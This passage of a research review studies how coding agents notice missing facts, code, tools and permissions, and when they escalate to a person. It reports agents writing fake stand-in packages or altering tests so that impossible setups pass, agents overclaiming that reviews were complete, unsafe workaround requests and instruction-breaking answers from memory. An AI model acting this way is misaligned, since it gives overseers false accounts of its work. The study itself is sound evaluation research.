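The models also did not all run in the same harness. The four Claude models ran in Claude Code, so the differences among them probably come from the models. GPT-5 ran only in Codex and GLM-5.2 only in opencode, and either harness may have made its model more likely to keep going. The GLM-5.2 result is especially doubtful. The researchers excluded opencode from the experiment on token use because it searched the wrong folder for the task, and the same fault may have affected these trials. GPT-5 is also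 several releases older than the GPT-6 Astra that Cuadron and Gupta tested.

An agent can notice a gap without reporting it. When Haiku created the absent file and filled in a value, it had evidently noticed that a file belonged there. In 96 additional trials with Haiku, the researchers left a placeholder in place of the value, and in half of them the placeholder stated that the value had been withheld for a trial. Haiku reported being blocked in 8 of 48 trials in one half and 5 of 48 in the other, a difference well within chance. At least some of its failures to report a gap therefore seem to come from how it responds to gaps rather than from failing to notice them.

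These gaps were also unusually easy to notice because a file that other files needed was missing. The login service's code loads and its tests run without the kiosk agreement, so Opus might not ask about the kiosks despite its perfect score.

### Why a log of reads cannot show the gap

If agents do not report what they lack, a harness might be used to infer it from its logs, which already record every file the agent opens. The researchers tried this with a reading score, which is the share of relevant files the agent has recently read. Files count as relevant if import statements (the lines that let one file use code from another) link them directly to the edited file.

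The log doesn't record facts the model learned in training, so it overstates the number of missing facts by however many of these the edit needs. On the login edit, it would show three missing facts instead of two, because the model had already learned about simultaneous requests. In a simulation of 124 edits for which every fact was available, the log still showed gaps in 119. Facts supplied in the prompt cause the same error if the harness counts only reads.

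Agents' efforts to compensate for missing facts can distort the measurements. As the researchers withheld more facts, agents tried to read the withheld files more often, which added activity to the log. Some agents wrote the missing files themselves. Counting those files gave a perfect reading score of 1.000 in a condition where none of the required facts existed, and excluding them lowered the score to 0.000. When every fact was missing, about 60% of the trials contained no edit, which left nothing to score.

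Import statements are also a poor guide to what an edit requires. In the tasks with secret numbers, the researchers knew every dependency, and import links covered only 40% of them. When they instead followed every name used in an edit, they found all the dependencies, but only 4% of the resulting links were real. Neither method would find the kiosk agreement, since no line of code refers to it.

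### The test on real repositories

The reading score did no better on SWE-bench Verified. Four agents attempted 100 of its tasks and solved between 1% and 39% of them. The researchers could recover enough detail from 122 runs with several edits to compare each agent's successes with its own failures. In that comparison, the score had an AUROC of about 0.49, no better than guessing. An earlier version had exceeded 0.92, but only because one of its components depended on whether the run had succeeded. The researchers removed that component and now do not claim that the reading score, or coherence debt itself, predicts success on SWE-bench.

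They offer two possible reasons. Import links may be a bad approximation of what these tasks require, as they were for the constructed tasks. Or the models may know the repositories well enough from training that they need to read less.

There is good independent evidence that models know these repositories. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave four models parts of each problem description from SWE-bench Verified but no access to the code. Every model showed clear signs of leaked knowledge, such as the names of the affected files, on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled details of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18%.

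Chen and colleagues then disguised the repositories by renaming files and functions, reordering code and rewriting some of it without changing its behaviour. Success rates fell by 6 to 14 percentage points. In the two models whose actions they broke down, more than 80% of the extra steps went into exploring the code. On one Django task, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix. The disguise did not lower GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on 110 tasks created after the model's release, which suggests that the earlier drop came from lost familiarity with the code rather than from harder tasks.

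Models also differ in how much they have memorized. *E2E-SWE* (2026) asks models to rebuild 186 public projects from written specifications, then measures what share of the 12-token sequences in their code also occur in the original. That share exceeded half on 30 tasks for Claude Fable 5, but on none for eight other models. Two agents with identical read logs could therefore have very different coherence debts.

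Reading before editing does seem to distinguish good agents from weak ones. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified and found that agents that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks, with a correlation of 0.68. This is compatible with the AUROC of 0.49. The agents they examined more closely started editing at about the same point on simple and complex tasks, so the timing of the first edit is more useful for comparing agents than for predicting which of an agent's runs will succeed.

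Some failures had little to do with finding the code. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 12 tasks that all 19 agents failed, though each needed only a small fix in one file. The best agents found the right file in all 12 cases and edited it in ten. In most cases, they misjudged where to make the change or how broad it should be. One bug in the plotting library Matplotlib doubled an image's resolution each time a figure was saved and reloaded. The agent tried to stop the resolution from changing on screen, when the fix was to save the original value. That agent would still have received a high reading score.

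### Declaring the facts before an edit

A read log records some of R but nothing about C, the facts the edit needs. The researchers propose that the harness require the agent to state each edit before making it and list the facts it depends on, with the file version each fact came from. For the login change, the agent might list the name of the cancelling function, with the current version of a file as its source, and "which clients refresh tokens", with no source. The second entry would show the gap before the edit was made, when the agent could still fill it.

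The harness could also check for facts that were out of date because another edit had changed their source, and for facts that one agent had read but never passed on to the agent making the edit. In 300 simulated runs, ordinary event counts could not distinguish these two problems from a fact that nobody had read, but the additional records identified the right cause every time.

The researchers also ran their logging software on a small Pydantic update. The program made its first edit without reading a required rule, so the log showed a debt of 1, and the edit failed its check. The program then undid the edit, read the rule, and passed on its second try with a debt of 0. The demonstration was scripted and the researchers supplied the list of required facts, so it shows that the records work but not that a model can write such a list itself.

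Two other methods do ask the model to state its decisions. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes one that interrupts an agent just before it writes code and asks where it chose to depart from the stated requirements. In one example, the agent called its choice the "simplest implementation" and "a judgment call". The agent must then check each choice against the task. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) has the model list its unstated assumptions alongside its code, so that a developer can change one and regenerate only the code that depends on it. Both methods ask for decisions the model has made, which are easier for it to list than facts it may never have encountered.

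A harness could not assume that the declarations were accurate. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files that fitted within their context windows. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, there was at least one file from which the agent did not read a single distinctive line. In more than half of those runs, the agent explicitly claimed that its review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. The agents wrote these reports after the work, and they may be more accurate about a single edit they are about to make. A harness can check its log to see whether an agent read a file, but it has no comparable way to check whether an agent knows something from training.

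An honest declaration can also be incomplete. An agent that doesn't know about the kiosks cannot list their resend behaviour as a required fact. It could still list "which clients refresh tokens" as something it does not know, and a developer who saw that before the edit could supply the answer.

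## Can an agent tell which code it still has to read?

An entry such as "which clients refresh tokens" records a gap in the agent's knowledge, but the agent still has to find the code that fills it. The reporting job is in the repository, and a search for the address that clients call to refresh a token would probably find it. The agent then has to judge whether there are more such clients to find or it can start editing. Several benchmarks compare the code an agent reads with the code its task required, so they first need a definition of "required".

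### What makes a piece of code necessary

An agent needs a piece of code if taking it away changes the outcome. To test this, a researcher can give the agent a set of code S, let it attempt the task many times, then remove one piece x and repeat the attempts:

effect of x = P(success | S) − P(success | S without x)

If the agent makes the login change correctly in 80% of attempts with the reporting job in S and in 10% without it, the reporting job's effect is 70 percentage points. The experiments that withheld secret numbers used the same test on single facts.

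The result depends on what else S contains. Suppose either the database module or the old script that created the table can tell the agent that the database holds scrambled tokens. Removing one of these files changes nothing, because the agent can read the fact in the other, but removing both breaks the edit. Somebody who removed one file at a time would wrongly conclude that the agent needed neither. Sufficient sets of files describe what the agent needs more accurately. One contains the token service, the database module, the phone app's login code and the reporting job. Another has the old script instead of the database module. Both sets are minimal, because the edit fails if any file is missing from either.

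How much a written description of a source file helps an agent depends on whether the agent can also read the file. In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, Arman and Molybog (2026) found that a good description raised the average share of tests passed from 8% to 71% when the agent could not read the file. The description did not help when the agent could read it.

Chance also affects the comparison. Sam-Bodden (2026), in *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, ran 70 tasks twice with identical prompts and the model's randomness setting at zero. Six tasks were solved in only one of the two runs. A single attempt with a file and a single attempt without it are therefore weak evidence of the file's effect.

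### Finding code and using it

Removing every file in turn would take too many runs, so most benchmarks have people mark the required code in advance. The benchmarks then score an agent's reading by recall (the share of the required code it found) and precision (the share of what it read that was required).

Suppose only the four files in the first sufficient set matter for the login change. The agent opens twenty files, including the token service, the database module and the phone app's code, but not the reporting job. Its recall is 3/4, or 75%, and its precision is 3/20, or 15%. Its F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is 0.25.

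The seventeen unneeded files use tokens and may distract the agent, but missing the one file it still needed will break the reports. The scores can also be unfair. If the agent had opened the old script instead of the database module, its recall would have dropped to 50%, even though it would have had the same information.

An agent can also fail to use what it found. Suppose the phone app saves the refresh token it gets at sign-in and sends the same one every time, so the change will break the app as well. The agent read that code at step six, while looking for a function name, but did not take it into account when it wrote the edit at step thirty. Its recall is still 75%, because recall counts code the agent read even if it didn't use it.

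### What agents read and what they list

The 1,136 tasks in *CONTEXTBENCH* come from 66 repositories in eight programming languages. The code marked for a task counted as sufficient if GPT-5 fixed the issue from it in at least one of five attempts. A second developer then removed anything that looked redundant. If GPT-5 failed every time, other developers marked the code again from scratch, and the group settled on a final version. The resulting sets of code are compact, but nobody tested whether each piece was necessary by removing it.

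Before submitting a patch, each agent had to list the code it had used to write the patch. The recall and precision figures below measure how well this list matches the marked code. They cover a 500-task subset, and all four models ran in the same simple harness.

| Model | File recall | File precision | Line recall | Line precision | Required code seen but not listed | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
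| GPT-5 | 68% | 71% | 61% | 30% | 18% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 67% | 59% | 37% | 20% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% | 75% | 31% | 53% | 43% | 36% |
| Devstral 2 | 66% | 69% | 40% | 49% | 44% | 40% |

The agents listed most of the required files but were much less accurate about lines. GPT-5 and Claude listed about 60% of the required lines, along with many that weren't required. Gemini and Devstral listed fewer lines and missed more of the required ones. The two models with higher line recall also solved more tasks, but four models are too few to establish a relationship, and GPT-5 solved fewer tasks than Claude despite slightly higher line recall.

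More advanced search tools did not reliably help agents find the right files. Among five harnesses running GPT-5, the simplest, which offers only basic shell commands, had the best file F1 (0.63). Prometheus, which searches a graph of the repository, read extra code and scored 0.40, but it solved the most tasks, 51% against 47% for the simplest harness.

If an agent saw code but did not list it, *CONTEXTBENCH* infers that the agent failed to use it. This measure is indirect, because an agent might use a line and forget to list it, or leave out a piece because another piece on its list contains the same fact. The figures therefore show that agents' lists are incomplete more clearly than they show why.

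The record of a single run is better evidence that an agent can overlook code it hasn't read, even when it has reason to notice the gap. One Django task concerned a time-zone setting that the framework ignored on several kinds of database. The agent searched for a function name that occurs only in the MySQL code, then focused on MySQL. It saw the SQLite and Oracle folders in a directory listing and even reproduced the bug on SQLite, but it never opened either folder and fixed the bug only for MySQL.

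### Stopping too early

For *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026), Qin and Xie took queries from real development work and asked which file an agent should read next. The queries include a review comment that an agent can't address from the reviewed file alone and a failing test whose cause lies elsewhere. Qin and Xie took the correct answers from the changes developers later made, so those answers may omit other useful files.

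On 287 of these queries, an agent built on GPT-5.4-mini reached none of the correct files in 35% of cases. Codex reached none in 27% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 29% with GPT-5.5. When the agents reached a correct file, they typically did so within two or three steps. Many of the missed files were not especially hard to find. In 17% of all cases, Codex with GPT-5.4 reached no correct file, but a search model that ranks code by similarity of meaning placed one in its top 20 results.

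A smaller experiment suggests that the agent sometimes stopped searching too soon. Qin and Xie gave Codex with GPT-5.5 up to 16 tool calls for each of 45 queries to find the relevant files and submit up to three. It averaged fewer than four calls and reached a correct file for 23 queries. When they started it off with randomly chosen files, none of them correct, it averaged more than eight calls and reached a correct file for 33. The improvement presumably came from the extra searching.

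However, the F1 of the agent's final choices rose only from 0.32 to 0.34. Even when the researchers gave the agent the correct files at the start, F1 reached only 0.63, partly because it also submitted other files. The agent had as much trouble recognising the right files as finding them. Each condition had only one run per query, so small differences may be due to chance.

### Reading more without gaining

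Agents can also keep reading without getting closer to a solution. Li, Zhang and colleagues studied this in *RepoMirage* (2026) by rearranging the repositories in SWE-bench Verified without changing what the code does. They routed imports through chains of intermediate files, hid the file that needed fixing among similar-looking decoys, and moved constants into separate data files.

In the original repositories, agents could often solve tasks after reading very little code. GPT-5 opened only one file in 54% of the tasks it solved. After the rearrangement, agents on eight models opened an average of 13.2 files, up from 4.8, and the share of tasks they solved fell from 67% to 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's share fell by 12 percentage points and Qwen3-Coder-Next's by 27.

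Li and colleagues had spread the same information over more files, so the agents had to read more. The order of the agents' actions is better evidence than the amount of reading that some of it was unproductive. The researchers classified the steps of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 as exploring, editing or testing. In the rearranged repositories, an exploring step was more likely to lead to another exploring step and less likely to lead to an edit, a pattern the researchers call "exploration drift".

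Li and colleagues also set tasks that required agents to work out the new structure, such as restoring a missing link in a chain of imports. GPT-5 restored the link in 11% of cases, and in 82% when it was given a short description of how the repository had changed and what each file was for. The researchers conclude that agents find the relevant files but fail to organise what they read. The description may also have helped by providing facts that the agent had not found.

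Extra reading is not always wasted. When Chen and colleagues tested agents on questions about their disguised repositories, the agents took 18% to 43% more actions, but their scores fell by less than five points.

### When no file has the answer

Sometimes an agent should stop searching because the repository does not contain the answer. For example, a Pytest user reported a crash during test runs on Windows and quoted Pytest commands and output. The fault was in Python 3.13.0, so Pytest's code needed no change. Qin and Xie collected 50 such reports, which maintainers had traced to another project, an outside service or a user's mistake. They added 32 artificial cases that paired a report with the wrong repository.

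The tests on these cases used three simple search methods rather than agents. Each method scored its best match and returned nothing if the score was below a threshold. With the artificial cases included, the threshold seemed to help one method, a keyword search, whose success rate rose from 46% to 50%. But the keyword search rejected all 32 artificial cases and only 34% of the real ones.

On the real cases alone, thresholds made all three methods worse. The keyword search fell from 50% to 29% because it rejected many queries that had an answer. Another method correctly returned nothing for 94% of the unanswerable reports, but it also returned nothing for 62% of the answerable ones. A match score measures how closely a report resembles the code, and a report about a fault in Python can resemble Pytest's code. An agent could do better by reading the matches and reasoning about them, but this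 experiment did not test that.

### What the next decision still requires

The code an agent needs changes with every file it reads. *The Missing Complement* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines what the agent needs at a given moment. The missing complement is a minimal set of unread code that, together with what the agent has read, supports its next decision.

Suppose the agent in the login task has read the token service and the phone app's code. It still needs to read the reporting job and either the database module or the old script. Once it reads the script, it needs only the reporting job. A score that counts relevant files individually would still give the agent credit for opening the database module next. Feng and colleagues count a set of files as complete only if it meets every remaining requirement, and they accept any of the alternatives for each one.

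The SERBENCH benchmark captures agents at 500 points in real tasks, from before the first search to just before an edit. Experts reviewed a list of the remaining requirements at each point, and 284 points had at least two requirements left. Two outside experts checked a random sample of 80, and both accepted 77 of them.

An agent's own account of its progress can be a poor search query because it tends to resemble the code the agent has already read. In a pilot on 21 of these situations, adding that account to the issue text in the query raised the share of the top ten results that the agent had already read from 18% to 53%.

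Feng and colleagues find the missing code by having a language model choose several pieces together. The model proposes a set, looks for code to support facts that the set does not yet establish, and then selects four to eight pieces. The first five pieces formed a complete set in 73% of cases, compared with 61% for the best conventional search method. When three or more requirements remained, the rates were 50% and 36%.

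These figures come from an easier task than the one an agent faces. The model chose from about 80 candidate pieces. These always included a complete set, because the researchers had drawn some of them from the known fix and the agent's later steps. When the method had to search whole repositories, it succeeded in 39% of cases, compared with 34% for the conventional method. In a third of the cases, the first 1,000 results of the initial keyword search lacked a complete set, so no later selection could have succeeded.

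The experiment also provides little evidence that a model can identify what its selection lacks. Most of the gain over a similar procedure that judged pieces individually came from asking the model for a set of pieces that were sufficient together and letting the size of that set vary. Showing the model its earlier selection added 0.2 percentage points, which is well within what chance could produce.

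Feng and colleagues then tested whether models needed the evidence by removing some of it. They first gave two models complete evidence for 52 repair decisions and asked them to point to the code that should change. Then they replaced every piece of code that could meet one of the requirements with the same amount of other code. The share of correct answers fell from 65% to 53% for DeepSeek-v4-flash and from 67% to 56% for Claude Sonnet 5. Because the amount of code stayed the same, the drop came from what was missing. In a separate trial of 23 full repairs, the number that fixed the reported problem fell from 11 to 8 after the same kind of removal, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

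### How little an edit can require

Once a model knows where to make a change, it may need very little surrounding code. Sam-Bodden gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 every SWE-bench Verified task whose fix spans several files, except one with a faulty test environment. The model had no tools, so it could not search or run tests. It received the affected files in one of three forms.

| What the model saw | Average length in tokens | Tasks solved |
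|---|---|---|
| The whole files | 25,426 | 19 of 70 |
| The code to be changed, with an outline of the rest | 8,629 | 23 of 70 |
| The code to be changed, with most of the rest deleted | 6,876 | 25 of 70 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The shortest version was about a quarter the length of whole files and did at least as well, but it also had the advantage of showing the model where to edit. The outlines, which listed the names and inputs of the remaining functions, made no detectable difference.

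This seems to conflict with the damage that Feng's team caused by removing one requirement, but the two experiments test different stages of the work. Feng's models had to decide where to make a change, whereas Sam-Bodden used the known fix to settle that in advance. In the login task, the shortest version would include the reporting job because a correct fix has to change it, so the model would never have to discover that the job existed. An agent may therefore need much of the code it reads only until it knows where the edits belong.

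The result also affects how to interpret recall. The code marked for *CONTEXTBENCH* includes the dependencies around each fix, and a model may not need all of them to write the fix, so an agent can leave out some marked lines without missing anything important.

A brief summary is not a safe substitute for the code being edited. Sam-Bodden used the tests for Python classes to create 45 questions about how the classes behave. Claude answered 27 correctly from the source code but only 4 from a summary of up to 180 tokens. It made no difference whether Claude or a much smaller model had written the summary. An agent that retains only a summary of a file after compaction may need to reopen the file before changing it.

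### Testing what an agent says it needs

In CONTEXTBENCH, agents finish their work and then report which code they used. Qin and Xie check the files an agent submits as relevant, but the agent chooses them after searching and does not use them to make an edit. After each step in SERBENCH, the agent writes down what information it needs, but the benchmark scores the code that search methods return. None of the three tests whether an agent can correctly say what it still lacks.

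A direct test would pause the agent partway through a task and ask it to list what it still needs to know. The list could include questions, so for the login change, "What else refreshes tokens?" should count as identifying the reporting job. A separate program or person would then supply only the code that answers each question. The agent would make the edit without searching further, and hidden tests would check the result.

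Two comparisons would give the result a scale. In one, the agent gets no further code, and in the other it gets a complete set:

value of the list = (P(success | listed code) − P(success | no further code)) / (P(success | complete set) − P(success | no further code))

If the login change succeeds in 10% of attempts with no further code, 30% with the listed code and 80% with a complete set, the list provides 20 of the 70 points that the complete set would add, or 29%. An agent could score well by asking for half the repository, so the test would also have to include runs with the listed items removed, singly and in groups, to see which ones mattered. This would take many runs, because reliably detecting a fall from 80% to 70% requires about 300 attempts under each condition.

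The wording of the question could affect an agent's answer. *Theory of Code Space* (2026) tests how well models report the dependencies in a codebase. Improving only the wording of the question raised F1 from 0.33 to 0.47 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.56 to 0.68 for GPT-5.3-Codex, but barely changed it for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A low score on a test that uses only one wording could therefore reflect a poor report rather than a lack of knowledge.

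The repositories should be private or disguised so that the model cannot fill the gaps from memory. The hidden tests would have to run the reporting job, or an agent that never asked about it would appear to have had all the context it needed. Some tasks should have no gap, to catch agents that always ask for more. Others should depend on something outside the repository, like the agreement about the payment kiosks, so that the correct response is to ask the developer.

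## Does an agent notice that a tool or permission is missing?

On the login task, the agent cannot reach the token database that the tests need. Gaps like this should be easier to notice than the agreement about the payment kiosks, because either the tool is absent from the agent's list or the agent tries something and gets an error message. The experiments suggest that what the agent does next is a larger problem than noticing the gap.

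### Removing the tools a task requires

An infeasible task is one that no agent can complete with the tools and access provided. It is difficult to create such tasks automatically, because an agent that loses one tool may manage with another. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, present a method called FeasiGen that looks for tools no successful run did without. Three models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) attempt a task with a fixed set of tools T. If all three succeed, FeasiGen compares the sets of tools they used, S₁, S₂ and S₃, and removes whatever the three have in common:

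remaining tools = T \ (S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ S₃)

Suppose the task is to move an airline customer to a later flight. One model looks up the customer, searches for flights and changes the booking. Another skips the lookup, and a third also uses a calculator. All three search for flights and change the booking, so FeasiGen removes the tools for those two steps and leaves the lookup tool and the calculator.

The method produced 1,036 infeasible tasks from 2,327 tasks in four public collections. Two annotators checked a sample of 283 and confirmed that 268 (94.7%) were infeasible. In eight of the other 15, a remaining tool could do the same job, such as a search engine in place of a dictionary.

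These are general tool-use tasks, such as calling functions and serving airline customers, and none involves repairing a codebase. The models also had unusually direct instructions. Before starting, they had to judge whether the available tools were sufficient and, if not, reply "STOP" and name what was missing. The results therefore show how well models detect a missing tool when told to look for one.

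Even so, the nine models wrongly continued in 23.5% to 73.9% of cases, averaged over the four collections. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate and the small model Qwen3.5-9B the highest. On τ-bench, which consists of long customer-service conversations, DeepSeek-V4-Flash continued in 99.1% of cases. The researchers examined 100 cases where a model wrongly continued. In 91 of them, the model gave a final answer without calling any of the required tools, although the instructions forbade it to substitute its own knowledge. The researchers suspect that the models had memorised some answers, since the tasks were public.

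A model can also avoid wrongly continuing by stopping too readily. Cheng and colleagues do not report how often models stopped on tasks they could have completed. Their combined score counts such stops as failures but does not separate them from tasks that a model attempted and got wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 59.6% of the original tasks and wrongly continued on 54.6% of the infeasible ones, while GPT-5.5 completed 51.1% and wrongly continued on 23.5%. GPT-5.5 may be better at noticing missing tools, or it may just stop more readily.

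The researchers also split the work between a planner, which breaks the task into steps before any tool call, and an executor, which carries them out. They report that the average rate of wrong continuation fell from 54.6% to 17.5%. The first figure matches DeepSeek-V4-Pro working alone and the second matches it executing plans by GPT-5.5, so neither is an average over all nine models. Most of the fall could come from handing the decision to GPT-5.5, which wrongly continued in only 23.5% of cases by itself. The reverse arrangement is better evidence that planning helps, because with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as planner and GPT-5.5 as executor, the rate was 7.3%, well below either model's rate alone.

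However, the pairs were tested only on infeasible tasks, so a planner that rejected every request would have scored a perfect 0%. One pair did score 0% on τ-bench. It is unclear whether planning makes models more discerning or only more cautious.

### Blocked in the middle of a repair

The best evidence on coding agents comes from *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark, ImpasseBench, takes 102 repair tasks from ten Python repositories and damages the agent's environment. The bug can still be fixed in eleven of the twelve conditions, and each condition calls for a particular response.

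| Kind of blocker | Conditions | Example | Appropriate response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting barrier | 6 | The agent cannot write to the source files | Ask for outside help |
| Blocked testing | 3 | The agent cannot read the test files | Save the fix and say that it is untested |
| Temporary fault | 2 | A Git command fails once | Try again |
| Nothing to fix | 1 | The reported bug is already gone | Report this |

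An agent fails the tasks with temporary faults if it asks for help at the first error, and it fails most of the other tasks if it never asks. Eight models attempted the tasks under every condition that applied, with a limit of 80 steps, for a total of 19,371 runs.

To judge whether an agent stopped at the right time, Chen and colleagues mark the step at which it has seen enough to know that it needs help. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in sqlparse, a Python library that processes database queries. The source folder belonged to root, the computer's administrator account, so the agent could read the files but not change them. The evidence is sufficient once the agent has had an edit rejected and has also either seen that root owns the files or tried and failed to change the permissions. A rejected edit alone is not enough, because the agent might be able to change the permissions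 itself. The detailed record of this run marks the evidence as sufficient at step 13, although the paper's opening illustration shows it at step 5. The agent then made another 67 tool calls and stopped only because it ran out of steps.

The requirements differ by blocker. For a missing package, the agent must have seen the failed import and a failed attempt to install or download the package. For a lost connection to the sandbox, it must have seen three failed calls in a row, because the temporary version of that fault clears after two. A program checks these rules against the log, so no model has to interpret the run.

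Under the lasting barriers, agents collected sufficient evidence in 98.6% of runs, after seven or eight steps on average, but 33.5% of the runs went on to use the whole budget. After collecting the evidence, agents made an average of 39 more tool calls, and only a fifth of the runs ended within ten steps. The agents could have stopped honestly, because the tool for finishing a task let them report that they had not verified the result and explain why.

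The 98.6% means that the decisive output was in the model's context, not that the model drew the right conclusion from it. A few further attempts can also be reasonable, because the rules do not require an agent to have tried every possible recovery, but dozens are harder to defend. In one condition, where the sandbox was permanently gone, 79% of Kimi K2.5's later calls exactly repeated an earlier one.

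Agents also requested unsafe workarounds in 3.8% of runs with lasting barriers, always after they had enough evidence that they were blocked.

### Giving the agent a way to ask

An agent escalates when it stops to ask a person for help with a problem it cannot solve itself. Chen and colleagues repeated every task with an added escalation tool and an instruction to use it for lasting problems. Calling the tool ends the run and files a ticket listing what is blocked, what the agent tried, what help it needs and when work can resume.

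In pairs of runs where the agent had sufficient evidence both with and without the tool, the share of runs that used up the budget fell from 34.0% without the tool to 6.7% with it. The average number of calls after the agent had sufficient evidence fell from 39 to 17.5, and the share of runs with unsafe requests fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. The evidence arrived at the same step with and without the tool, so the tool and its instruction changed how agents responded to a barrier, not how quickly they found it. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the tool from that of the instruction.

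The figures below cover all the runs with lasting barriers, except for the first column, which covers the same tasks without any blocker.

| Model | Normal tasks solved | Used up budget, no escalation tool | Used up budget, with the tool | Filed a ticket | Tickets rated sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72% | 0% | 0% | 91% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 71% | 0% | 0% | 94% | 92% |
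| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 41% | 1% | 94% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66% | 49% | 12% | 82% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60% | 90% | 26% | 69% | 60% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 57% | 87% | 14% | 82% | 53% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 51% | 1% | 0% | 49% | 72% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 43% | 1% | 0% | 20% | 87% |

The pooled figure of 33.5% combines models that behaved very differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 nearly always ran out of steps, while both GPT-5.6 models always stopped on their own. Haiku was also among the models that rarely reported a missing fact in the coherence-debt trials. Skill at repairing code does not explain the pattern, because the two Qwen models solved the fewest normal tasks yet almost never ran out of steps. The Qwen models tended to declare the work finished but unverified, and often still did this when they could have asked for help.

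### The case of the missing package

The escalation tool made almost no difference when the blocker was a missing package. Agents filed a ticket in only two of the 264 runs that had both this blocker and the tool. Not filing one may often have been the right choice, because the tests can need a package that the repair does not. In a later experiment with Qwen3-Coder 30B, the agent never asked for help with a missing package and still fixed the bug in 46 of the 90 runs with a known outcome.

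*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), a student report from Uppsala University, removes that ambiguity. The agent had to set up a repository so that its tests would pass, but the tests required a package it had no legitimate way to obtain, such as one on a company server it could not reach. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a stand-in for the package or altered the tests. In the basic setup, Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna did one or the other in all 16 of their runs.

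Adding a tool for reporting problems changed nothing. Neither model used it in 48 runs, perhaps partly because its list of problem types did not include missing packages. A direct rule against stand-ins, with an instruction to stop and report, worked much better. Luna followed the rule in all 16 runs. Qwen wrote a stand-in in only three, but in the other 13 it continued until it reached the step limit. When Matter combined the rule with the reporting tool and ended each run as soon as the agent filed a report, neither model wrote a stand-in, and 15 of Qwen's 16 runs ended with a report of failure.

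The same combination did not transfer easily to other software. In Repo2Run, an existing setup agent, the tests still passed in 13 of 16 impossible runs, even with a proper reporting tool. The figure dropped to zero only after Matter replaced Repo2Run's prompt, which heavily emphasized passing the tests, and removed a reminder about the tests that followed every step.

Agents in these experiments plainly noticed that a dependency was missing. In an earlier trial with a weaker version of the rule, one agent wrote that it should report that the environment could not be configured. It then reconsidered and described its stand-in as "providing the missing dependency that the project requires". The experiments covered only two models and two kinds of unobtainable package, so the results are weak evidence of how common this is. They show that an agent can recognise a missing dependency, recall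 a rule about it and still carry on, so a tool for asking for help is of limited use unless the instructions make clear that stopping is acceptable.

### Reminders from the harness

Because Qwen3-Coder 30B seldom used the escalation tool, Chen and colleagues added a monitor to its harness. The monitor watches for telling combinations of errors, such as a rejected edit, root ownership and a refused permission change on the same file. It then adds a message that lists these observations, asks the agent to review what it can still do, and offers a partly completed ticket. The agent can ignore the message.

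The researchers tested the monitor on 102 tasks from SWE-bench Verified under five lasting barriers. When the agent asked for help, a script removed the barrier and let it continue with its remaining steps. The agent asked for help in 42.5% of runs, up from 16.3%, and produced a correct fix in 21.8%, up from 7.6%.

Only runs that asked for help had their environment restored, and no run succeeded without this. The monitor worked by prompting more requests rather than by improving the repairs, since runs that asked succeeded at similar rates without it (47%, 39 of 83) and with it (51%, 111 of 217). Most of the new requests came from the two conditions in which the agent could not read or could not write to the source files. Requests did not increase when the sandbox had vanished, because the monitor does not send messages about connection errors.

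On 149 tasks without a blocker, the agent succeeded 50.3% of the time without the monitor and 49.0% with it. This result did not meet the standard Chen and colleagues had set beforehand for showing that the monitor does no harm. But it is only weak evidence of harm, because the monitor sent no messages in those runs, so the small difference must come from the model's randomness. The more serious limitation is that the experiment tested only one small model, and only on barriers that the monitor's rules were written to recognise.

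### Stopping too soon and explaining too little

ImpasseBench found that agents given an escalation tool, which lets them ask for help, rarely used it when they didn't need to. In one of the temporary faults, the sandbox rejects two calls and then recovers. Agents with the tool asked for help in ten of 816 runs with this fault, and nine of those ten requests came from GPT-5.6 Terra. In all ten runs, the agent submitted an empty patch for a bug it could still have fixed.

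In each of the ten runs, the first error came from the editing tool. Terra asked for help in nine of the 15 runs in which the editing tool failed first, but in none of the 87 in which a shell command failed first. It may have concluded from the editing tool's failure that it could no longer change any code. Terra and Kimi hit the same error in 14 other runs and kept going. All 14 runs produced a patch, and eight of the patches passed the target tests. In ten of the 14, the agent switched to shell commands and never used the editing tool again.

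A justified request can also be hard to act on. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra rate 3,149 tickets without telling it which model wrote them. It rated 74.1% as giving the recipient enough information to begin. Nearly all the tickets fully described the blocker and the help required, but 35.7% described the agent's progress incompletely. On the login task, for example, an agent might write that it cannot reach the token database but omit that it has already changed the service and tested nothing. The developer who grants access would have to read the code or the log to find out the state of the work.

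The ratings come from a model, and nobody has checked how well they agree with human judgement. Terra's own tickets also received the highest ratings. Still, the gap between the ratings for describing the blocker and those for describing progress is too wide for small rating errors to explain. The obvious remedy is to add fields for completed and untested changes to the ticket form, which already had fields for the problem, the evidence and the attempts made.

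### Tools that would have helped

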